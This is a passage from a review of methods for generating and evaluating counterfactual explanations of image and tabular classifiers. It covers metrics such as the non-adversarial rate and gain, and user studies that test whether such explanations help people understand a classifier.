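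The first step is to build a library of explanations from training images that the classifier labels diseased. A tool called ReX divides each image into four parts, blanks out different combinations of them, and records which versions the classifier still labels diseased. It then subdivides the parts that matter and repeats the process from other starting divisions. This ranks the pixels by how much they contribute to the label. ReX then collects top-ranked pixels into a small set that is enough to keep the label "diseased" when everything else is blank. For an explanation to be "complete", blanking out only those pixels in the full image must also change the label.

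To explain a new healthy image, the method finds the most similar diseased image in the library and lists the pixel values in that image's explanation. It places a small rectangle on the healthy image where that explanation was centred, shifts every pixel inside it one step towards the nearest listed value, and runs the classifier. If the decision does not change, it keeps shifting the pixels until the image is too far from the original, then starts again with a larger rectangle. Once the decision changes, it smooths the edges. Nothing in this procedure is random, and users can place the rectangle themselves to test whether changing one anatomical structure is enough to change the decision.

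Kelly and colleagues compared this method with a GAN and a diffusion model, both designed for medical counterfactuals, on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images. The classifier had classified all these images as healthy, in some cases wrongly. A counterfactual counted as a success only if it flipped the classifier's decision and stayed within a given distance of the original image. One of the distance measures was LPIPS, which compares how a trained vision network responds to two images and matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do.

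With complete explanations, the method succeeded on 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and on 67% of the skin images within 0.48. It did better than both generators at small distances. On the skin images, the generators succeeded more often once larger changes were allowed, but some of the diffusion model's outputs then showed a completely different sample.

The GAN flipped the classifier's prediction for most of the brain scans but changed the scans drastically. Pixel by pixel, every counterfactual differed more from its original than 99% of pairs of scans in the dataset differ from each other. The GAN's outputs also resembled one another much more than the original scans did. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence that the GAN had learned one simple transformation and applied it to every scan. That would be a problem with the generator, but they add that shortcuts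 learned by the classifier may have made it worse, so even here it is not entirely clear which model was responsible.

The comparison is limited because both generators ran with their published default settings, and careful tuning might have kept their outputs closer to the originals. The main criterion also suits a method built to make small changes. Clinicians have not yet tested whether the images help them, and Kelly and colleagues leave that test to future work.

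Their claim that every change can be traced to a causal explanation is true of the pixel values and the default location, but not of the arrangement of the pixels, which the method discards when it sorts their values into a list. The rectangle may therefore end up with the grey levels of a tumour but not its shape. The evaluation measured whether the classification flipped and how close the counterfactual stayed to the original image, and an adversarial patch could score well on both.

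Kelly and colleagues respond that they want to audit the classifier, and that an auditor should find out if a medically meaningless change makes it predict a disease. This is convincing for an engineer who is looking for weaknesses, but a doctor who wants to know which features of a scan the classifier normally uses may learn less from such a change.

### The case for a model of real data

Many researchers think a search without a model of real data will mostly find adversarial noise. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann et al., 2025) tested this by removing the diffusion model from its method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE).

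To detect adversarial flips, they trained a new network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and checked whether the counterfactuals flipped its decisions too. They call the result the non-adversarial rate:

$$\mathrm{NA} = \frac{\text{flips in both networks}}{\text{flips in the original classifier}}$$

Noise that exploits one network's particular weights should rarely work on another, whereas a closed mouth should look less like a smile to both.

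The test used artificial images of a square against a plain background. With the diffusion model, SCE flipped every decision, and 96.1% of the flips carried over to the new network. Without the diffusion model, SCE flipped only 48.5% of the decisions, and 41.4% of those flips carried over. This is direct evidence that a model of real data can help, although it comes from one method and one very simple dataset.

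But a generator doesn't prevent adversarial flips. DiME also uses a diffusion model, and only 28.4% of its flips carried over on the same images. On photographs of faces, 91.0% of its changes to smiles carried over. Bender and colleagues argue that classifiers have small irregularities even among realistic images, and that a search can exploit these too. SCE therefore follows the gradient of a smoothed imitation of the classifier. Without the smoothing, it flipped only 2% of the decisions.

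The smoothed imitation is another model between the classifier and the reader, although SCE checks the result with the real classifier. Luu and colleagues object to a similar addition in DVCE, an earlier method that uses gradients from a second classifier trained to resist attacks. When the two classifiers' gradients point in very different directions, DVCE mainly follows the second, so the picture may show what that classifier has learned. Luu and colleagues' method omits the second classifier and allows changes only in a region important to the original label, much as CLEAR does.

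### What else to measure

The non-adversarial rate is one of a larger set of measures. Bender and colleagues start from three requirements that William Swartout and Johanna Moore formulated in 1993 for explanations of expert systems. Fidelity means an explanation accurately describes what the model does. Understandability means the audience can grasp the explanation, and sufficiency means it contains enough information to act on.

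A second measure of fidelity, the dominant rate, applies when two features compete, such as the brightness of the square and that of the background. Suppose a classifier follows the background in 80% of the cases where the two disagree, but only 40% of the counterfactuals mainly change the background. The dominant rate is then 40/80, or 50%. A low value means the counterfactuals tend to change the feature that matters less to the classifier.

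They measure understandability by how strongly a change is concentrated in one feature:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{average size of the other changes}}{\text{size of the largest change}}$$

In the worked example, the legs change by 1, the colour by 0.5 and the background by 0.8, so the sparsity is 1 − 0.65/1 = 0.35. Changing only the legs would score 1. Sufficiency is measured by generating two counterfactuals for the same image and comparing their directions of change. If a classifier uses two features, two nearly identical counterfactuals will clearly show at most one of those features.

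These measures require a list of meaningful features and a way to detect them in an image. For photographs of faces, Bender and colleagues used a network trained to recognise 40 attributes, so the evaluation depends on another black box.

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, had already proposed two checks of this kind. They found that common measures of closeness and realism often reward tiny adversarial changes. Their oracle score is the share of counterfactuals on which the classifier and a separately trained network agree. They warn that this score may reflect the second network more than the classifier, and that an attack might fool both.

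The Label Variation Score uses a separate network for each of several attributes and records how much each network's output changes between the original image and the counterfactual. If a counterfactual adds makeup to a face, the output of the lipstick network may change, but that of the smiling network should not. The score helps detect changes that accompany the intended one, but it does not show whether they affected the classifier being explained.

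### Flips that carry over for the wrong reason

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that some adversarial patterns work on every classifier trained on the same data. Such a pattern would pass the non-adversarial rate test, and could also do well on the other measures if it fooled the network that reads the features.

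SCE seems to have had this problem. In a test with a classifier of blond hair, 96.5% of its flips carried over, compared with 82.7% for DiDAE, the new method in the 2026 paper. But when Bender and colleagues looked at sixteen randomly chosen photographs, SCE had often added masks and textures to the faces. Bender was the lead author of both the SCE and DiDAE papers, so he is partly criticising his own earlier work, although the criticism also favours his new method.

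They now give most weight to a measure called gain, which tests whether counterfactuals can help to repair a classifier. A teacher, who may be a person or a reliable model, looks at images that changed the classifier's decision. If the feature that ought to determine the label hasn't changed, the image goes into the training set with its original label. After retraining, they measure accuracy on real images, averaged over groups so that rare combinations count equally:

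$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

Gain is the share of errors removed, so raising accuracy from 80% to 90% is a gain of 50%. Training the classifier on meaningless noise should produce little gain. For blond hair, DiDAE had a higher gain than SCE (35.5% versus 23.4%) but a lower non-adversarial rate.

Gain is a sensible addition, but it doesn't measure whether the changes come from the classifier or the generator. It depends on the teacher and requires knowing which feature should determine the label. It also evaluates a whole set of images, so it can't identify which change in a single image caused the flip. And images can be useful for training because of what the generator has learned, as with the extended galaxy images by Cao and colleagues.

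The same experiments show that when changing a feature doesn't flip the decision, this is only weak evidence that the classifier ignores that feature. The blond-hair classifier had learned to use both hair colour and sex. When DiDAE changed only one of them, the other still supported the original label, and the decision flipped about half the time.

Bender and colleagues also check whether an edit still works after decoding. Their method predicts in the latent space which edits will flip the decision. It then decodes each edit into an image, runs the real classifier on the image to confirm the flip, and encodes the image again to confirm that the intended latent feature moved. For a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, one latent direction had 309 predicted flips, but only 4 passed both checks. For another direction, which corresponds to jets of water, 92 of 444 passed.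 Counting only the predicted flips would have made the first direction look almost as important as the second.

When re-encoding verifies a flip, it confirms only that a number in the latent code moved as intended. Other things in the picture may have changed too. For example, edits meant to add railway tracks to ImageNet photographs often recomposed the whole scene.

### Using the classifier's own features

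Another way to reduce the generator's influence is to choose the change inside the classifier. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, use the features that an image classifier computes just before its final decision. At that point, the boundary between two classes is flat, and their method, Mirror-CFE, treats it as a mirror. If *z* is the image's feature vector, and the difference between the two classes' scores is *w*ᵀ*z* + *b*, the method moves *z* along this line:

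$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{w^\top z + b}{w^\top w}\,w$$

At *k* = 0.5 the point lies on the boundary, and at *k* = 1 it is the reflection of the original across the boundary. The score of 1.8 in the worked example would fall to 0 at *k* = 0.5 and to −1.8 at *k* = 1. Intermediate values of *k* produce a series of images in which users can watch the features change.

Mirror-CFE uses only the classifier to determine where to move an image's features, but it still needs a trained decoder to turn the new features into an image. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained the decoder to keep each counterfactual close to the original image, it produced images that looked like the original but contained invisible noise that changed the label. They replaced this rule with one that keeps the relative distances between images similar to the distances between their features.

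One way to detect hidden noise is to blur the counterfactuals and run the classifier on them again. On handwritten digits, blurring reduced the share of images assigned to the target class from 100% to 61% for one earlier method and to 79% for another. For Mirror-CFE, the share was still 99%.

A flip that disappears after blurring is suspicious, but other results from Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that one that survives may still be adversarial. On images of blood cells, a standard adversarial attack kept its 99% success rate after blurring. Mirror-CFE's first flips, taken just past the boundary, also scored 99% on blood cells and clothing, yet Chowdhury and colleagues describe most of the examples they show from these datasets as adversarial. Larger values of *k* gave more visible changes.

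### Faithful and plausible examples

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) examines how well a counterfactual matches what the classifier has learned about a class. It begins with a handwritten 9 that three methods altered so that the classifier would label it a 7. The classifier was very confident in that label for all three results, but one was almost indistinguishable from the original and another looked like an adversarial example. Only the result from REVISE, the latent-space method, looked much like a 7. Confirming that the label changed is therefore not enough to choose between the three counterfactuals.

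In their definition, a counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the real data for the wanted class. It is faithful if it could have come from the distribution that the classifier has implicitly learned for that class. To sample from the second distribution, they start with a random input and repeatedly change it to raise the classifier's score for the class, adding a little noise each time. They then measure average distances:

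$$\text{implausibility} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} d(x', r), \qquad \text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} d(x', s)$$

Here *R* contains real examples of the wanted class and *S* contains the samples drawn from the classifier. Lower values are better for both.

Their own method, ECCCo, has no generator by default. It adds two penalties to the usual search, one for inputs to which the classifier gives a low score for the wanted class, and one for inputs about which it is uncertain. These are results for a table of housing data:

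| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Direct search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Networks also trained to model the data | Direct search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Networks also trained to model the data | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Networks also trained to model the data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

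For the ordinary networks, plausibility and faithfulness conflicted. REVISE gave the most plausible examples, while ECCCo gave the most faithful but least plausible ones. Altmeyer and colleagues would say that if a classifier has learned an unrealistic representation of a class, its explanations should be unrealistic too. When the classifier had also learned to model the data, REVISE and ECCCo were about equally faithful and both were fairly plausible.

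REVISE, which uses a generator, was slightly more faithful by this measure than direct search, the simplest method without one, even for the ordinary networks. The measure probably favours ECCCo, because the samples come from a process similar to ECCCo's search for inputs with high scores for the wanted class. The measure also requires the classifier's gradients, so it cannot be used on decision trees, and its results depend on the choice of distance.

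This notion of faithfulness also differs from the one the undoing test examines. The formula compares the finished example with samples from the classifier and leaves out the original input. It therefore can't show whether a particular change, such as the change to the background in the worked example, was needed.

For tabular data, one can also test whether a flip is an accident of the search. Laugel and colleagues consider a counterfactual justified only if a path connects it to the training data. To look for one, they generate many points around the original case, keep those that the classifier puts in the wanted class, and link any two that are very close together. If no chain of links leads from the counterfactual to a correctly classified training example, they widen the area and try again. In one simple example, a classifier that correctly classified 98% of unseen cases still had an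 isolated pocket with no such connection. The test is designed for data with few features. It can miss small pockets if it uses too few points, and it can connect separate regions if the links are too long.

### The checks in order

It makes sense to begin with the checks that need only the classifier and the finished example, and to train new models only for examples that pass:

1. Run the classifier on the input, on its decoded version and on the counterfactual. If the decoded version already has the new label, the flip comes from the reconstruction.
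2. Undo each change separately, then apply each one alone to the decoded original, and record the scores. A change that has no effect either way probably comes from the generator. If a change matters in only one of the two tests, features interact, and combinations need testing.
3. Blur the counterfactual slightly. If the original label returns, the flip probably depended on fine noise.
4. Repeat the search with different random seeds, and look at results for randomly chosen inputs. If very different inputs lead to nearly the same picture, the generator may be applying one standard transformation. If the same input leads to unrelated changes each time, chance determines which explanation the user sees.
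5. For tables, look for a chain to a correctly classified training example. If there is none, the counterfactual may lie in a pocket that no data support.
6. Train a new network to imitate the classifier and run it on the counterfactual. If the label does not change there, the flip probably depends on the first network's particular weights. If it does change, inspect the image for masks, textures or other patterns that might fool both networks.
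7. Keep the generator but replace the classifier with one known to use a different feature. If the counterfactuals stay much the same, they describe the difference between the classes in the data, whatever the classifier does.

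## Testing whether people understand the classifier better

A counterfactual can teach people nothing about the classifier even if every change it shows matters to the classifier. To test what people learn, researchers have asked them to rate explanations, predict the classifier's decisions, name the features it uses, or do a job with its help. Such studies are uncommon. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only 7% of papers on counterfactual methods compared competing algorithms in tests with people.

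### Why a good rating is weak evidence

Ratings are the easiest answers to collect, and they suit some questions, such as whether a sentence makes sense or which change a loan applicant would rather make. But people can't tell from an explanation alone whether it describes the classifier correctly. If a counterfactual adds glasses to a face and removes the smile, both changes may seem sensible even though the classifier responds to only one.

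Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether people know when an explanation has helped them. Undergraduates saw a classifier's decision about a film review or a person's income, along with an explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the explanation showed the reasons for the decision. They also predicted what the classifier would decide about an altered version of the input. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. Both ranges include zero, so the ratings may not indicate how well people understood the classifier, though Hase and Bansal note that they have not proved this.

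Another problem with asking about trust is that people can trust a classifier when they shouldn't, and then more trust is a bad result. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated app that advised diabetics on insulin. Counterfactuals did not improve people's knowledge compared with no explanation, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

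### Predicting the classifier's decisions

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its decisions, and Hase and Bansal tested this in two ways. In forward simulation, participants study examples and then predict the classifier's decisions on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the classifier's decision on it, then predict the decision for an altered version.

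Such a test is easy to design badly. Many explanations reveal the decision they explain, so Hase and Bansal never asked participants to predict the classifier's decision on the same input that an explanation described. They measured each participant's accuracy before and after showing explanations, using the same questions. They chose inputs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which meant participants could not do well by giving the true answer. Participants also had to answer every question, because letting them skip some would favour explanations that apply only to a few cases.

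Hase and Bansal's results were mostly inconclusive. They collected 2,166 predictions in 39 tests of five kinds of explanation. Without explanations, participants were right 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME, which approximates the classifier around one input with a weighted sum, raised accuracy on incomes by 11.3 points. A network that classifies by similarity to stored examples, and shows the most similar one, raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points. Only these two of 20 overlapping comparisons were significant, and we would expect one significant result by chance even if no explanation had any effect.

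One of the five methods produced counterfactuals. It generated altered versions of the input, picked the one that changed the decision with the fewest edits, and showed the classifier's score after each edit. Hase and Bansal group it with latent-space methods, but it edits words and table features directly and uses latent distance only to break ties. It lowered people's accuracy by 1.9 points on film reviews, with a margin of error of about 13 points, and raised it by 5.3 points on incomes, with a margin of about 10. The test was too small to tell whether these counterfactuals helped.

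One question illustrates why counterfactuals might not help people predict the classifier's decisions. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The counterfactual changed three words to give "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", which was labelled negative. Participants then had to predict the label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". To use the counterfactual, they would have to know whether "sappy" caused the flip and whether "teary" affects the classifier in the same way. The correct answer was "negative", and only 7 of the 13 responses, across all explanation methods, were correct.

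In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) got a much more favourable result with generated images. They trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a pair of generators to turn X-rays it labels healthy into ones it labels diseased, and vice versa. The generators translate whole images, without searching over latent vectors. Training penalises them when the classifier's decision does not change. With this penalty, 94.7% of the images flipped the decision, compared with 37.8% for the same design without it.

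For the user study, Mertes and colleagues analysed data from 118 people, only eight of whom reported any experience in health care. Each person saw 12 X-rays with either counterfactuals or one of two kinds of explanation that highlight important regions of the image. A slider faded the original into the explanation. People in a pilot had tended to assume that the classifier reasoned as they did, so the researchers asked participants for their own diagnosis before asking them to predict the classifier's. The classifier was wrong on half of the X-rays. People with counterfactuals predicted its decisions significantly better than those with either kind of highlighting. They also reported more satisfaction, more trust and more confidence that they could detect pneumonia in future.

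The counterfactuals probably revealed the answers. Participants predicted the classifier's decision for the same X-ray that the explanation described. As they moved the slider, the lungs became clearer if the classifier had labelled the X-ray diseased and cloudier if it had labelled it healthy. Anyone who understood that a counterfactual shows the opposite decision could work out the original one without learning anything about pneumonia or the classifier. The highlighted regions gave no such clue, because the researchers had removed the highlighting for evidence against the decision after it confused people in the pilot. The study also had no group that saw only the X-rays. It shows that untrained people can read these counterfactuals, but a test of understanding would have to use X-rays for which participants had seen no explanation.

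Earlier tests with images are no more conclusive. Delaney and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 26 people learned to tell bird species apart. Those who were shown the image regions that distinguish the species were right 77.8% of the time, compared with 71.1% for those without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a larger experiment, 1,150 people drew everyday objects for a classifier to recognise. When it failed, seeing other people's drawings of the intended object improved participants' understanding of the system, but seeing similar drawings of different objects did not. The drawings they saw came from an existing collection, so a counterfactual made from the person's own drawing might have worked better.

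### Finding planted biases

Sixt and colleagues avoid the problem of revealed answers by asking which features matter to the classifier in general. They knew the correct answers because they had generated the images of abstract animals and could change one attribute at a time. Colour gave the classifier additional information when an animal's legs were too close to the middle position to tell the two kinds apart. The shape of the blocks also tended to differ between the two kinds, but gave the classifier no information in the unclear cases. Posture and background were unrelated to the kind of animal.

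The baseline was a grid of 50 images in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other, with no explanation method involved. Of the 43 people who used only this grid in a first study, 86% recognised that the legs mattered but only 49% recognised that colour did, so a better method had room to improve on it.

For the main study, Sixt and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to three groups. One group saw the grid. Another saw counterfactuals, with each row showing one animal gradually changing from one kind to the other. The third saw "concepts", sets of images with highlighted regions that represent patterns the network has learned. Participants watched three short tutorial videos and had to pass a comprehension test after each one. They then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the classifier and wrote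 down their reasons. They earned a bonus for every correct answer.

After excluding people whose written reasons showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, the researchers analysed 192 participants. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactuals | Grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Relevant | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
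| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals and the grid did not differ significantly. Participants shown concepts scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants often expected the highlighting to mark exactly the feature that mattered, but it usually covered the whole animal.

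Counterfactuals and the grid had similar totals, but counterfactuals did much better for legs and colour and much worse for the background. These differences were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, although Sixt and colleagues had not planned the comparisons. Someone looking for a hidden bias may accept a few false alarms in exchange for finding the colour more often, but someone who has to tell a customer why a classifier rejected her may not.

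The grid seems to have failed to reveal the colour bias because many participants looked for a rule without exceptions. One reasoned that if colour mattered, all animals of one kind would have the same colour. Most participants who reasoned this way missed the bias, whichever explanation they saw. A row of counterfactuals makes a tendency easier to notice because the same animal changes colour from one picture to the next.

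The same property caused the errors about the background. Sixt and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the attributes from the pictures, and found that the background shifted by an average of 0.045 over a row, about a fifteenth as much as the legs (0.662) and a tenth as much as the colour (0.440). In their written reasons, 29 people said the background did not change and 21 said it did. Of those 21, nine thought the change was too small to matter, but 12 wrongly concluded that the background was relevant.

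The classifier was an invertible network, so it could generate the counterfactuals without a second model. This makes the test unusually favourable to latent-space counterfactuals, and the study does not show how well they work when a separate black-box model generates them. A separate generator could add reconstruction errors and more irrelevant changes, which would probably mislead more people. It might also produce clearer pictures, and only a direct comparison could show which effect is larger.

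The researchers excluded 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group for poor written answers, but only nine of the 80 in the grid group. If counterfactuals confused more people, and the most confused were the ones excluded, the 84.5% is too high. The correct answers are also open to some dispute. Changing the animal's posture, meaning how far it bends, flipped 3.6% of the classifier's decisions, almost as many as the 3.9% for block shape. Sixt and colleagues count only shape as relevant because its effect has a consistent direction, while the effect of posture is random. That definition is reasonable, but a participant who called posture relevant was not entirely wrong.

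### Doing a job with the explanation

An explanation may also help people perform a task, whether or not they can describe how the classifier works. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) introduces an online game in which players keep a pack of aliens and try to find out what to feed them. They choose up to six leaves of each of five plants, and a model calculates how much the pack grows or shrinks. More of plant 2 helps the pack grow, but only in combination with certain amounts of plant 4 or plant 5. After every second round, players see what choices would have given a better result.

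Half of the players saw the closest such choice. The other half saw the closest one that also appeared in the model's training data, which the researchers call a plausible counterfactual. The researchers expected plausible counterfactuals to help more because they show what the data look like. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74. Players who saw the closest counterfactuals instead had significantly larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds, although the difference over the whole game was not significant.

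The two groups rated the helpfulness of their feedback almost identically, at 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5. The better players also did not know more about the rules. When asked which plants mattered, they judged an average of 2.85 out of five correctly, which was not reliably better than guessing. The other group averaged 3.21, which was reliably better than guessing, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. People can therefore do better at a task without being better able to say how the model works or finding the explanation more helpful.

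Plausibility is the main reason for searching in a latent space, so this result is a reason not to assume that plausibility always helps. But the result probably does not apply to images. The players had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so no diet could seem more natural to them than another, and the closest counterfactual was a small change to five numbers they could read. In a photograph, the closest counterfactual is often an adversarial example, where the change is invisible to people.

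Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, tested latent-space counterfactuals with radiologists. Their method uses a separately trained autoencoder to help explain the classifier. It computes the gradient once, at the X-ray's latent code, and moves the code by different amounts along that direction, whereas Latent-CF recalculates the gradient after every step. The decoded images form a short video in which signs of a disease grow or fade. Over the video, the classifier's prediction usually ranges from 30 percentage points below its original value to 5 points above it, so the decision may not change.

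Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, looked at 240 X-rays in which the classifier had detected one of six conditions. It was wrong in half of the cases. They saw every X-ray twice, once with three standard kinds of heatmap and once with the video and a heatmap derived from it. Each time, they rated their confidence in the classifier's prediction from 1 to 5. A helpful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. The videos raised it by a significant average of 0.15 points for correct predictions and by a nonsignificant 0.04 points for wrong ones.

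The radiologists therefore became slightly more confident when the classifier was right, but no better at noticing when it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues had expected lower scores for the wrong predictions and take the result as a reason to worry about overconfidence. Because only two radiologists took part, the result is also weak evidence about radiologists in general. The autoencoder also removed some of the evidence before the search began. For X-rays that showed the condition, reconstruction alone lowered the classifier's predicted probability by 0.12 on average.

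The radiologists' comments were more encouraging than the scores. Both preferred the new method, and one suspected that the classifier sometimes detected a collapsed lung just because the patient had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. That suspicion is specific enough to test by removing the tube from the image. But the radiologist formed it after looking at all the explanations, so it may not have come from the videos.

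In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model. One group saw only the model's prediction. The other groups also saw either the importance of each feature, a single counterfactual house, or a range of values for each feature that would lead to a different prediction. Only people who saw the ranges estimated prices significantly better than those without an explanation. People who saw a single counterfactual also did better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

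In the next part of the experiment, participants saw only the features of a house and had to guess what the model would predict. None of the explanations made a significant difference. Röber and colleagues also let people choose between their own estimate and the model's, and the group that had seen ranges chose the model more often. This may explain why that group's estimates were better in the first part. The model was generally more accurate than the participants, so anyone who stayed closer to its prediction would do better even without understanding it. The ranges also did not differ significantly from the other two kinds of explanation, which weakens the paper's claim that they are superior. Still, it is plausible that a range tells people more than a single counterfactual, which gives only one point on the other side of the boundary.

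### The counterfactuals people make themselves

Delaney and colleagues reversed the usual procedure and asked people to produce counterfactuals. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. For each one, the students were told the correct digit and the network's answer, and they edited the image to help the network classify it correctly. Half of them were told to make the smallest possible changes. In a pilot study, five others did the same with 30 misclassified drawings of objects.

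The researchers then compared these edits with the results of four algorithms. People changed the digits much more than three of the algorithms did, even when they were told to change as little as possible. They also preferred to add meaningful parts. When the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, they drew rotor blades, whereas the algorithms made small pixel changes or failed to find a counterfactual.

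The fourth algorithm was the latent-space method REVISE. Its changes to the digits were about as large as the human ones by one of two distance measures. The results looked like complete digits, but the network's average confidence in the new label was only 0.33, compared with 0.94 for the human edits and around 0.6 for the other algorithms. On the drawings of objects, REVISE often found no counterfactual.

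Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble typical members of the other class. But their experiment measured what people draw, and drawing a clear 5 is a natural way to help a network that failed to recognise one. The students did not know where the network's boundary lay, so they could not have shown it. The researchers also averaged everyone's edits of an image before most comparisons, which may have made the result look more typical than any single drawing. An explanation of the classifier may need to include changes that no person would think of.

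This also explains why the result need not conflict with the alien game. The players had to find out how an unfamiliar model worked, and small changes helped them. The students already knew what a 5 looks like. A typical 5 shows the reader what the image should have been, but a barely altered image shows more about what the classifier will label a 5.

### Can automatic measures replace people?

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so most researchers calculate measures such as closeness and plausibility instead. Liedeker and colleagues tested whether such measures agree with people's opinions. They generated counterfactuals for three tabular datasets, on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and selected 85 that varied widely on seven automatic measures. They then analysed ratings from 167 people, who judged whether each explanation was accurate, understandable, plausible, detailed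 enough and satisfying. The answers to the five questions were so similar that the researchers combined them into one score.

Across all 85 explanations, only one of the seven measures was significantly correlated with this score. It was the trust score, which compares the counterfactual's distance from training examples of two classes:

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{pred}}}$$

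Here *d*<sub>pred</sub> is the average distance to the three nearest examples of the class the classifier predicts, and *d*<sub>other</sub> is the same for the closest other class. A counterfactual at distance 2 from its new class and 3 from the closest other class scores 1.5. The trust score's correlation with the ratings was 0.307, so it accounts for about 9% of their variation. The other six measures, including the number of changed features and the distance from the original, each had a correlation below 0.1 in absolute value.

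Within single tables, some correlations were stronger, but they differed from table to table. For mushrooms, Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, people seemed to prefer explanations that changed more of the features important to the classifier. For heart disease, no measure was significantly related to the ratings. With only 25 to 30 explanations per table, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships.

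Even the directions of the correlations are in some doubt. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the average ratings in the paper follow that scale. If the correlations do too, people liked explanations less when the trust score was higher, and the preferences reported for mushrooms and obesity are also reversed. Liedeker and colleagues interpret higher numbers as better, so they may have reversed the scale before this analysis. Most of the correlations are weak whichever way the scale runs.

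Combining measures did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven measures with five kinds of prediction model. On average, every kind they report predicted the ratings of unseen explanations worse than guessing the mean. In their detailed example, the best combination used three measures and explained a third of the variation, and adding more measures made the predictions worse.

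In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), 20 people compared two counterfactuals for each of 20 rejected loan applications. They chose the one closer to the original in 63.81% of cases, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers had deliberately chosen pairs for which plain distance favoured one option and a weighted distance favoured the other, so this figure does not describe loan explanations in general. The weights reflected the researchers' own view of how hard each feature is to change, and the result shows mainly that participants disagreed with them. For example, one participant would rather have moved from a private to a government job than ask for a smaller loan.

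In a second study, with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues learned separate weights for each person from a series of choices. They also allowed for changes so large that a person would reject them outright. Their model predicted preferences with 84.37% accuracy. This is a good way to tailor advice, but it still requires asking each person. It also measures what applicants are willing to do, and someone can prefer a smaller loan to a new degree without understanding the bank's model.

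Both studies used tables with readable columns, so neither shows whether automatic measures match people's judgements of decoded images or sentences. The match could well be worse for images and sentences, because distances in pixel or latent space are harder to interpret than a difference in income. Even a measure that matched people's ratings perfectly would not be enough if ratings fail to predict understanding, as the results of Hase and Bansal suggest. A more useful measure would predict how well people do on a test of their understanding of the classifier.

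Some researchers replace the person in that test with a language model, which reads an explanation and predicts the classifier's next decision. This is fast and gives an answer that anyone can check. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its subtitle that such simulators can bypass the explanations. A language model can often tell that a film review is negative without any explanation, and will then correctly predict a good classifier's decision from the review alone. Researchers would at least have to compare the model's accuracy with and without the explanations, and include many cases in which the classifier is wrong. Even then, a language model might use a pattern that no human reader would notice, or overlook a slight change of background that misleads people.

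### A study to copy

The artificial animals are a good starting point because the correct answers are known and no participant has seen them before. The most important addition would be a group that receives counterfactuals from a separate generator. Since the classifier in the original study is invertible, the same decisions can be explained with and without a second model:

| Group | What participants see | What the comparison measures |
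|---|---|---|
| Grid | Images sorted by the classifier's score | The baseline for all other groups |
| Own inverse | Counterfactuals from running the classifier backwards | Against the grid: whether latent-space counterfactuals help |
| Second model | Counterfactuals for the same classifier from a separately trained generator | Against the own inverse: what the second black box adds or costs |
| Wrong classifier | Counterfactuals from that generator for a classifier that ignores colour | Against the second model: whether people learn about this classifier or only about the two kinds of animal |

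Every group should see the same number of images. People in the last group receive misleading explanations, so the researchers need ethical approval and should tell them so afterwards.

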